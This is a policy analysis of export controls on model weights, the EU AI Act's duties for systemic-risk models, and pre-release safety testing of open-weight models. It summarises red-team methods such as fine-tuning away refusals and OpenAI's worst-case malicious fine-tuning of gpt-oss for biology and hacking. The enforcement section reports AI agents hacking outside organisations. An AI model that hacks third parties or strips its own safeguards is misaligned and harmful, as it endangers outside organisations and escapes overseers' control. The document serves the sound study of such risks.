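A control limited to weights made in America would have missed models trained in other countries, so BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to things made abroad with certain American technology. It treated the data centre as a plant and the chips and servers as its major components. If those components were subject to US export rules, so were any closed weights trained there with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their destination. The weights remained subject to the rules even after the model was compressed or trained further on other hardware. BIS argued that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers relied on chips made with American technology.

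Suppose an Indian company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on such chips in Mumbai. It would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Dubai, even if no American took part in the sale.

The situation was less clear when a foreign-owned company trained its model inside the United States. If the American subsidiary of a Singaporean firm rents a computing cluster in Texas, the cloud provider can give the subsidiary the finished weights without exporting anything, but the subsidiary can then send them to Singapore in minutes. BIS added this situation as number 28 on its list of "red flags", signs that an exporter should look more closely at a transaction. The warning applied whenever a provider helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and the 18 partner countries. The provider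 was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer that one was necessary. Otherwise it risked aiding and abetting a violation. BIS did not forbid the training, and a customer that lied about its plans might still have got the weights.

### The exemptions

Classification 4E091 did not apply to "published" weights, which in export law roughly means weights made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. WilmerHale concluded that many open-weight models would be exempt, depending on their licences. A developer that let people download a model but forbade them to pass it on might not have qualified for the exemption.

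BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the strongest open-weight one. To express this as a formula, let *N* be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, according to a combination of widely used benchmarks. A closed model trained with *C* operations needed a licence only if

C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ N

The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy would jointly determine the strongest open-weight model. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask BIS to do it. The threshold was 10^26 while *N* was below that figure and became *N* once *N* rose above it. Because the threshold could never fall below 10^26, this mechanism did not address more efficient developers.

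The last exemption concerned companies that take an open-weight model, train it further on their own data and keep the result private. The new weights are closed, and a large enough model would have come under 4E091. According to the explanation that BIS published with the rule, such a model stayed exempt if the additional training, *A*, was within this limit:

A ≤ 2 × 10^25 or A ≤ 0.25 × N, whichever limit is higher

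WilmerHale gives lower figures, 10^25 operations or 10%, again whichever is higher. The difference would rarely have mattered in practice, because ordinary fine-tuning takes far less computation than either limit. Even under the lower one, a company could have added more training to Kimi K2.5 than Moonshot used to create the model.

### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS wrote that, "for now", the economic and social benefits of publishing weights without a licence outweighed the risks. It mentioned small research groups that study model safety or cyberdefence, and small companies with expertise that the leading developers lack. Many of the best translation programs came from small firms using open-weight models. Governments and independent researchers could also examine open-weight models themselves.

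In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models less powerful than the best closed ones. It attributed the difference to the greater compute behind closed models and to methods that their developers kept secret. The argument for leaving open weights uncontrolled therefore relied on this lag, and would have weakened if the lag had shrunk. BIS repeated NTIA's commitment to monitor the risks and consider what to do if they increased.

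The rule exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open-weight model because a hostile government or terrorist group has no reason to steal a model when a better one is available to everyone. Requiring a licence for these weaker models would cost their developers money without protecting anything.

BIS's reasons for restricting closed weights and exempting published ones are hard to reconcile for an open-weight model at the frontier. BIS defended strict licensing of closed weights by arguing that a single diversion could be extremely harmful. A terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and further copies would be difficult to stop. This reasoning applies at least as strongly to a model that its developer posts on a website. BIS could accept both positions in 2025 because it believed the published models were less dangerous. It did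 not set a capability level at which its view of publication would change.

### What happens when a large open model appears

As an example of how the exemptions work together, suppose every existing open-weight model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the threshold for closed models is 10^26. A developer then publishes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and officials decide that *N* is also 3 × 10^26.

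| Model | Training compute | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model A | 5 × 10^25 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Closed model B | 2 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Exempt |
| Closed model C | 5 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| The new open model | 3 × 10^26 | Does not exist | Exempt |
| Private version with 2 × 10^25 more | 3.2 × 10^26 | Does not exist | Exempt |
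| Private version with 10^26 more | 4 × 10^26 | Does not exist | Licence needed |

Model B is as capable as before, but its developer can now sell the weights to the Brazilian bank without a licence. The private version with 10^26 operations of extra training needs a licence because it exceeds both the BIS limit, now 7.5 × 10^25, and WilmerHale's lower figure of 3 × 10^25.

The publisher could be in any country, so a Chinese company could have ended American controls on American models by publishing the weights of a better one. This might have happened quickly. If officials had ranked models by Raschka's index, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would have exempted every closed model more than 64 days old, and the control would have covered only the few models still ahead of the open frontier.

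The result would have depended on how officials estimated *N*. Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matches GPT-5 but took far less compute. If officials had assumed Moonshot's methods, *N* would have been about 6 × 10^24 and the release would have changed nothing. If they had assumed OpenAI's, it would have been about 6 × 10^25. A developer with inefficient methods might also have needed a licence for its closed model while anyone could freely download a more capable open-weight model.

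### Whether the control would have widened the gap

The control on weights would not directly have changed any of the three dates that determine the lag. Developers could still have trained models, sold access to closed ones and published open ones whenever they liked, so the control would not have slowed an open-weight developer that already had enough compute. The rule's chip limits were more ambitious, because BIS set one of its allowances to keep approved data centres in most countries about 12 months behind the largest training clusters.

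The rule might have prevented the gap from closing suddenly. If thieves stole the weights of a leading closed model and posted them online, anyone could have a model at the public frontier that day, or at the internal frontier if the model was unreleased. Keeping the weights out of poorly protected data centres makes this less likely. The security requirements might have had some practical effect, because BIS expected American developers to store models abroad in order to serve foreign customers well. BIS also hoped that a staged spread of closed weights would give people time to understand each generation of models and prepare safeguards, though an open-weight developer could skip those stages by publishing its weights.

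The rule may have given some developers a reason to publish their models' weights. Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on controlled chips and wants to supply it to a ministry in Kenya. The company needs a licence to send the ministry a private copy, and BIS will probably refuse. If the company posts the weights publicly, the ministry can download them without a licence, but so can the groups that BIS most wanted to keep away from such models.

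This incentive to publish was probably weak for the leading American developers. They sell access through APIs, which the rule did not restrict, and publishing would have let competitors offer the same model. The incentive would have mattered more to a foreign company that was undecided about publishing, or whose customers insisted on running the model on their own machines. Such customers outside the partner countries might also have turned to open-weight models, since they could not easily get the weights of the best closed ones. This demand could have helped open-weight developers, though probably not enough to shorten the lag noticeably.

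### Was it largely symbolic?

Critics can point out that 4E091 covered no known model when it took effect and exempted published weights, which anyone can download. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 later that month, and the rule did not affect them. BIS believed that developers of the most advanced closed models already guarded their weights closely, so the rule largely prohibited transfers that those developers did not want to make. The expectation that new models would soon cross the threshold was only partly right, since Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 fell below it, in which case the model may have been exempt.

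BIS wrote the rule to prevent theft and diversion, and for that purpose it made sense to protect only models more capable than the best open-weight ones. The requirements for foreign storage and the warning to cloud providers addressed real ways that weights could be stolen or diverted. BIS had also reserved the option of acting on open weights later, and extending an existing licensing system would be easier than creating one.

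Extending the rule to open weights would have been a much larger step. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, and so destroy the openness that makes the models useful. It expects such controls to hurt American open-source AI without doing much about foreign risks, and they would do little about misuse by people within the United States. It prefers decisions about individual models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

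The critics seem right about uncontrolled users, who would have had the same open-weight models on the same days with or without 4E091. But this resulted from a choice BIS made openly. It is impossible to know whether the control would have prevented any thefts, because the government never enforced it.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. On May 13 the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The department called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Kharon, a company that researches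 sanctions and trade risks, reports the further objection that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

These objections mostly concerned the chip limits and the ranking of countries. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had opposed the rule from the beginning. The department promised a replacement but gave few details. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes Under Secretary Kessler, the official in charge of export controls. He wanted to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, an aim much like the Biden administration's.

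The announcement did not repeal the rule. An agency can remove a regulation only by issuing a new one, and the old text remains in the Code of Federal Regulations until it does. GAO noticed that in the web version of its press release, the department wrote that it had "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF version it wrote that it had "initiated" one. When GAO asked, the department answered that it had only begun the process.

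At the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO considered whether the department should have submitted its announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a new rule to both chambers and to GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to reject it. On May 12, 2026, about a year after the announcement, GAO concluded that the department did not have to submit the planned repeal because it was not yet a final action. But GAO decided that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted, because it applied to every company and suspended obligations such as the licence requirement for weights. The department had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion.

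A company that sent 4E091 weights to a customer in Brazil in December 2025 without a licence would have broken a regulation that was still in force, though the government had promised not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury warned clients that the time limit for bringing cases was five years, long enough for another administration to take a different view. It advised them to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since a later repeal might not settle the legal status of exports made before it. Companies could reasonably argue that they had relied on the government's promise.

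The formal repeal came 18 months after the announcement, on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This regulation rescinded the diffusion rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that 4E091 was removed, although BIS kept a few of the old rule's chip provisions. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, from an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026), lists the other deletions, including the foreign direct product rule for weights, red flag 28 and the definition of "model weights". The repeal is already in effect, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

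BIS has not replaced the control on weights. The new restrictions in the November regulation cover chips, chip factories and data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The government has used other means to restrict closed models. In June 2026, as Khawam describes, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive requiring a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. The directive applied only to Anthropic and set no general threshold. Open-weight models remain outside export licensing, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that they are apparently also outside the voluntary federal review of new models that the White House completed in August 2026.

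An American developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations can therefore publish the weights, as it could under the diffusion rule. It can now also send them privately to the Brazilian bank, unless it has received a directive of its own.

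## The European Union's duties for models with systemic risk

Unlike the American diffusion rule, which exempted published weights, the European Union's AI Act gives the developers of the most advanced models the same duties whether or not they publish the weights. The Act, a general law on AI, entered into force on August 1, 2024. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but they have to test it, keep its risks acceptable, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Some of these tasks become very difficult once anyone can download the weights.

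### How a model comes under the duties

The Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation as examples.

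Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it considers the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to these.

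The test therefore combines a fixed threshold with a relative one. The Commission can change the figure of 10^25, which becomes outdated as models need less compute to reach a given capability, but it had not done so by July 2026. The capability level that the figure is meant to indicate rises automatically as the most advanced models improve.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations in training a model, or of learning that it will pass that threshold. Developers reserve chips before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the number of operations beforehand and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may therefore learn of a model months before anyone can download it. This early warning may be the most useful part of the law for open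 weights, because the developer can still change its plans.

Developers may estimate training compute by any method they believe accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, so a developer could in good faith report 10^25 operations for a model that took 1.3 × 10^25 and stay outside the presumption. Distillation leaves more computation uncounted, because developers count the operations used to generate private training data but not those used to train the model that generated it. If a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations on answers that took another 10^24 to generate, the total is 9 × 10^24 and the laboratory has nothing to notify, even if training the model that generated the answers took fifty times as much.

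Article 52 lets a developer above the threshold argue in its notification that its model doesn't present systemic risks. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason, because in its view a model with safeguards still has those risks. It may accept benchmark scores showing that the model isn't among the most advanced.

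This could help open-weight developers whose models trail the frontier. They could cite estimates like CAISI's, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. The guidelines don't specify how many months would be enough. If eight months were enough, the duties would be concentrated on open-weight models closer to the frontier, but a model as dangerous as the frontier models of eight months earlier would be exempt.

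Designation lets the Commission cover models that the compute threshold misses, such as Kimi K2.5. The criteria in the Act's annex include the number of parameters and the size of the training data, according to *Annex 13*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission also mentions capabilities, number of users and access to tools. Users of open-weight models are hard to count because people who run a downloaded copy don't register with anyone.

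Timing is a worse problem, because the developer of a designated model takes on the duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. The AI Office will often learn of an efficient open-weight model only when the developer publishes the weights, and by then the developer can no longer withhold them.

### What open-source developers are excused from

The Act excuses some open models from part of the paperwork that it requires for general-purpose models. The exemption ends at systemic risk.

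| Obligation | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Excused | Required |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Excused | Required |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Excused | Required |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
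| Public summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Does not apply | Required |

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer can't charge for it. A licence that allows only research, or that requires companies with many users to pay, doesn't qualify. Developers may forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public, provided the restrictions are proportionate.

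Many developers neglected even the remaining obligations before enforcement began. EuroProspects, a European policy website, reported that 88% of the Chinese open-source models it reviewed were accessible in the EU, but that developers had disclosed basic training data for only 12%.

The exemption gives open-source developers a reason to keep training runs just under 10^25 operations, because they then avoid both the extra paperwork and the duties on risk. Developers with efficient methods need not lose much capability by doing this.

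### The four duties once the weights are public

Article 55 sets out the duties for models with systemic risk. Most of the practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies.

Publishing a model's weights hinders evaluation less than it hinders the other duties. A developer has to test its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model cause harm, and can do this before release. The Code asks signatories to try as hard as realistic attackers would to draw out a model's abilities. For an open-weight model, that means testing a version with its refusals removed and some further training. Evaluation becomes easier after release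 because the AI Office can download the model and test it without the developer's cooperation.

Risk mitigation is much harder, because a provider's usual controls don't apply to downloaded copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the Code acknowledges that published models are difficult to monitor. The Code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on the models. It also requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer distributes the model. An open-weight model's trained refusals would rarely meet that requirement.

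Removing dangerous material from the training data is more robust, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge. Moonshot cut hacking data from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before it released the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The duty calls for this kind of measure, though there is no evidence that Moonshot took it because of European law. Another option in the Code is to offer the model through an API before releasing the weights.

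Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They point out that many standard controls assume a developer can monitor use or withdraw a release. They conclude that the capability levels that trigger extra precautions should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

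Incident reporting depends on the developer finding out what happened. The Code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer of a closed model can search its logs. If a criminal group attacks a hospital with a downloaded model, the only logs are on the group's own server, and the developer may never learn which model the group used. If the developer does find out, it can publish a corrected version, but Tse and colleagues note that only users who install it will get the fix.

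The Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or delete them. This matters before an open release because a thief who posted the weights early would cut short the testing and any defender-first window, the period in which selected defenders have the model before the public does. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A strong open-weight release can therefore relax the security obligations for weaker closed models. The American diffusion rule had a similar exemption.

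### Deciding whether to release

The Code's requirement that signatories judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before releasing it is the part most likely to delay open weights. Each signatory defines in advance what level of each risk it will accept, with a margin for error. If it doesn't judge the model's risks acceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict access or keep the model off the market. The company makes this judgement itself and explains it in a report to the AI Office, but doesn't need the office's approval.

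Suppose a laboratory finds that its new model, with the refusals removed, could help a novice produce a dangerous virus. The laboratory might accept the risk of selling access through an API, where it can filter such requests and ban customers, but it could hardly accept the risk of publishing the weights, because the novice could then use the full model without those safeguards. If the laboratory followed the Code, customers would get the model on the planned date but uncontrolled users would have to wait, so both the public and the internal lag would grow.

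A signatory doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, create a materially different danger or differ in some other way that would foreseeably increase the risk. A developer probably couldn't use its own closed model as the reference for an open-weight one, because publishing the weights increases the risk. A comparable open-weight model would be a better reference.

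However, the reference model must either have been on the market before July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The strongest recent open-weight models come from companies that haven't signed the Code, so another developer probably couldn't use them as reference models to avoid outside evaluation.

### Who signed the Code

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Before enforcement began, the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported 29 signatories, not including Meta or the Chinese developers.

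The companies whose open-weight models are closest to the frontier have not signed the Code. Several signatories, including Amazon, also publish weights, but their models are less capable. Mistral, the leading European developer, trailed the top American and Chinese models by 6 to 12 months, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*.

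Companies that haven't signed the Code are still subject to the Act and have to show that they fulfil their duties in some other way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The Commission has told them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing therefore saves effort for companies that intend to comply, but makes little difference to any that plan to ignore the EU.

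### Who answers for a modified model

People constantly alter and republish open-weight models. The Act attaches its duties to the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, with *C* operations in the original training and *M* in the modification, the person becomes a provider if

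M > C / 3

A company that retrains a model originally trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would exceed the limit if it used more than 10^25 operations of its own. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and that model has systemic risk, the limit is instead a third of the legal threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the retraining exceeds the limit, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk, and its provider has to notify the Commission.

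Hardly anyone who downloads a large model will spend that much. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that amount. The Centre for Future Generations found that thousands of versions without safeguards were already available on Hugging Face, a download site for AI models. By the rule of thumb, the people who make such versions have no duties under Article 55.

The Commission might still be able to reach some of them. The compute figure is only an indication, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards arguably affects the risk. But the Commission would have to depart from its own rule of thumb, identify the person, and show that they acted commercially.

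Much of the responsibility stays with the original developer. The Commission treats heavy modifiers as providers because the original developer can't foresee what they will do. This suggests that the developer should foresee easy changes, including the removal of refusals, when deciding whether to publish the model.

### A Chinese laboratory posts its weights

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and posts the weights on a public download site under a permissive licence. It also sells access to its models through an API.

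The model is on the EU market. The Act applies wherever a developer is based, and the European Commission treats the first upload of a model to a public repository, for download in the EU, as placing it on the market. The download can be free as long as it is part of a commercial activity, and the laboratory's paid API makes that easy to show. The laboratory, not the download site, is the provider. It remains responsible for the model even if a German company builds it into an app, though that company is responsible for the app itself.

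The laboratory should therefore have notified the Commission around the start of training, appointed a representative in the EU, and assessed and reduced the risks before release. If it did none of this, the AI Office could respond in steps. Christoph describes three powers:

- It can demand documents and information about the model and its training.
- It can evaluate the model, which in this case it could simply download.
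- It can require the laboratory to reduce the risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The laboratory could obey a recall by deleting the file from its page, blocking European visitors and ending API access to the model. But a user in Paris who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue is just over $3 million, so the maximum fine for a company of that size would be €15 million. A fine that large would hurt the company, but it would presumably be hard to collect if the company had no European assets and few European customers. Christoph doesn't discuss collection.

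The laboratory might try to avoid the law by excluding the EU. If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, the Commission treats a company that later builds the model into a European product as its provider. The German app maker would then have to evaluate and mitigate the risks of a frontier model it didn't train, and would probably choose a different one. The Commission has not said whether a notice on a download page that Europeans can still open would be clear enough, and such a notice wouldn't stop a criminal group from using the model.

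Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 comes close to this example. The company published the weights on July 27, 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*), six days before enforcement began. The early release doesn't protect Moonshot from enforcement, because the duties already applied and the Commission can now fine developers that still don't comply.

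It is less clear whether Kimi K3 passed the threshold. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), but many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a word or part of a word. A standard approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where *N* is the number of parameters used per token and *D* the number of training tokens. If Kimi K3 used all its parameters every time, it would have passed 10^25 after about 600 billion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use. If it used 50 billion, it would have needed about 33 trillion. An outsider can't settle the question from the size of the file, and the AI Office might have to ask Moonshot.

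### Enforcement so far

The digital omnibus, the main recent amendment to the Act, did not change these duties or the 10^25 threshold. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The original law gives developers until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, into compliance.

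The European Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a company's practices, and to use its formal powers if the dialogues aren't enough. Its capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement started, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

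The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules involved developers of closed models. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. A month earlier, a Commission spokesman had warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information about the incidents and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

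There is little sign of action on open-weight models, such as orders or fines. MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* reports, citing an internal document, that the AI Office was closely monitoring DeepSeek, partly because malicious actors might misuse its models.

### Deterrent or paperwork?

In theory, the duties could deter open releases near the frontier. A developer that releases weights has to plan for people removing its safeguards, can't rely on filters or bans, and remains responsible for a model it no longer controls. A cautious company with a large European business might well sell access and keep the weights private. The effect would be strongest for the most capable models and would grow as models became more dangerous.

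Another reading is that the duties mostly produce documents. A developer judges its own risks, nobody has to approve the release, and the weights remain available if the judgement is wrong. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute.

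The record so far supports the second reading for the developers that matter most to the lag. Chinese companies released Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro while the duties applied, and European law is not known to have delayed the release of a leading model's weights. The duties more plausibly deter American and European developers, but their open-weight models are already behind, so withholding them wouldn't change what uncontrolled users can run. If the duties also slow the release of closed models, they could shorten the public lag.

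Four months of enforcement is little to judge by, and the Commission has some leverage it hasn't used. A Chinese developer that wants European customers for its API might filter its training data more thoroughly or delay releasing its weights to avoid losing them. This would affect what uncontrolled users can run only if the Commission pressed the developer between the notification and the release, because a later order couldn't recover copies already downloaded.

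## Tests that decide whether weights may be released

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that wants to keep a dangerous model away from users it can't control has to discover the danger before release. Some developers now test for this. If the model is too good at something harmful, they can change it, sell access without publishing the weights, or keep it in-house. A failed test lengthens the open-weight lag if no other developer publishes an equally capable model. If the model passes, testing affects at most its release date.

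### How a release test works

The tester begins by choosing a harm and deciding who might cause it. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes describing that person or group by six attributes, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and time. The choice of actor affects the result, because a model that adds nothing to what a state weapons laboratory can do might still greatly help a student.

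The tester then measures how much the model helps. Developers can test a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters and refusals in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. They cite evidence that removing safeguards makes a bigger difference in larger models.

Next, the tester compares the result with a threshold. An absolute threshold is a level of capability that the developer considers too dangerous to release, whatever else is available. A marginal threshold limits how much the release may add to what people can already get. The developer then publishes the weights, alters the model and tests it again, or withholds it.

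Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, according to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still sell access to the model and watch for misuse. A developer of open weights with the same test result has to decide whether an inconclusive result permits release, and that decision may matter more than the exact threshold.

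### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public example is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI had postponed it for safety reasons, according to Özcan and colleagues. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions, whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The first question uses an absolute threshold and the second a marginal one. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

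To answer these questions, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities.

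For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web, answer specialist questions, and find errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a small practice system to find a hidden string of text.

They then compared the fine-tuned model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

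| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how about biological threats | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
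| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

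OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI published the weights, though Wallace and colleagues conceded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

The margin in biology may have been small. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that field, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was close to o3 on several tests. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. On the other hand, they did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so their comparison overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was. Better fine-tuning methods may appear later, and they will work on weights that passed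 a test in 2025.

### Meta's closed and open releases

Meta applies the same standards to open, closed and API-only models, according to its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The company tests each model before and after adding safeguards and releases it only if the remaining risk is "moderate or lower".

Meta's risk rating for Muse Spark, a closed model it introduced in April 2026, shows how much can depend on safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the unprotected model as "high risk" for chemistry and biology. Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting persistent misuse and monitoring users' behaviour over time. It did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that users would not have the weights.

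That assessment could justify offering Muse Spark inside Meta's own products, but not releasing its weights. Anyone who downloaded them could use the unprotected model, which Meta had rated high risk. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), Meta could not rule out high risk in hacking either for the next version.

PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on October 15 under the name Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the company gave the model additional safety training and that the model met the thresholds for release. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report.

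Meta did not explain in the announcement how the open model could pass without the monitoring that had protected earlier versions. It may have found that the underlying model was less dangerous than it had feared. If Meta relied mainly on the additional safety training, the result is less reassuring, because users can undo that training by fine-tuning the model.

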